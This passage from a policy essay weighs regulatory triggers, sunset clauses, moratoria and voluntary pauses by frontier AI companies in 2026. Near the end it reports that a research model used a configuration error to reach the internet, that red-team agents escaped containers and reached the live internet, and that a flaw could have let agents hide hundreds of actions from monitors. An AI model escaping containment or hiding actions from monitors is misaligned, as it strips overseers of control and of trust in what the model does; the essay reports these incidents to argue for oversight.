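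METR has questioned Anthropic's judgements about this risk. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for automated research among its policy changes, and the company said that its models had not reached that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

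On 10 November Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models, and that a day earlier it had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic deserves credit for declaring the threshold met before the evidence required it. But a law should not let a company set and change the threshold, measure itself against it and decide when it has met it.

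Secrecy is harder to deal with. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but an official inspector with full access could decide whether a company had reached a legal trigger without publishing those causes.

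A trigger also has to leave officials time to act. If abilities double every four months and the agency needs eight months to put its rules into force, the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the level legislators want to prevent. If abilities double every seven months, it can be set at just under half that level. A trigger based on training compute would give earlier notice than one based on the pace of research, which is particularly likely to be late because officials can measure acceleration only after it has continued for some months.

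### Laws and moratoria that end

Sunset clauses deal with the opposite mistake, a law that turns out to be too strict or aimed at the wrong thing. A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, but the expiry date does not guarantee that anyone will look at the evidence. Congress set its 1994 ban on assault weapons to expire after ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Congress also set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

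Applying a sunset clause to an entire AI law would be risky. If Congress was deadlocked when the law expired, protection would disappear, possibly when it was most needed, and the industry could end the law by blocking a single vote. The power to stop a dangerous model should not expire. Congress could more safely put an expiry date on details that age quickly, such as compute thresholds and lists of banned abilities, and keep the old versions in force until it agreed on new ones.

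A moratorium suits the period when people know that something may be dangerous but don't yet know how to make it safe. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on precautions. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experience showed that most of the work was safe. The moratorium was useful because the biologists had specific questions to answer and a meeting where they could answer them. They also had few commercial rivals, and public money paid for most of their work.

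The conditions for ending a moratorium matter as much as its length. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end after a department had opened and issued its rules, which would show administrative progress but not necessarily better alignment. A moratorium based on Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning would end when researchers had passed agreed tests, for example by reliably finding faults that another team had deliberately hidden in a model. It should also let researchers experiment on existing frontier models, since otherwise they might never pass the tests.

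A short compulsory wait could be easier to pass. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei now suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would set a minimum length for each round of an intelligence explosion, but it would do little about a dangerous model that a company had already built.

The devices work best together. Congress could write the rules now, have the strictest ones take effect when a measured trigger is met, and set an expiry date for the numerical thresholds. Such a law could be acceptable both to someone who expects AGI in 2050, because it would impose little burden until then, and to someone who expects it in 2027, because the strictest rules could take effect without another vote.

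### Whether companies stop by themselves

Deciding when to regulate would not be urgent if companies could be trusted to stop when they should. The two leading companies did stop some of their work more than once in 2026.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then gradually let the work resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It was also cautious because early tests suggested that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training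 for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This pause was broader, covering the training and internal use of its frontier models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of agents attack its own defences, and they escaped their containers, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research had found further flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its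 working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Both pauses were real, and the second revealed faults that might otherwise have been missed. But OpenAI chose what to stop and when to restart, and each pause followed a failure it could hardly ignore. It could repair leaky containers in 11 days, but a problem with the models' goals might take years to fix, and nothing OpenAI did in 2026 shows that it would wait that long. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said while announcing the August measures that the company also had to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere. That gives OpenAI a reason to improve safety quickly, but also to keep any pause short.

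Anthropic's delay was less a reaction to a particular accident. On 30 November Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian report, says pretraining will now start in January and notes that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November. The delay is small compared with the acceleration METR found. Anthropic's research continued during the delay, but even if a company that makes two years of progress in a year stopped all its research for six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 years of progress.

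Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

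A respectable argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take its place. But the change makes Anthropic's restraint depend on its position in the race. The promise is weakest when competitors are close behind, which is also when companies cut safety most in the race model. If two companies with equally good models both followed this policy, neither would have to stop, however dangerous both models were.

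Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Nobody outside the company can enforce that promise. A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same point would remove the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its 2023 commitment, at least with regard to American competitors.
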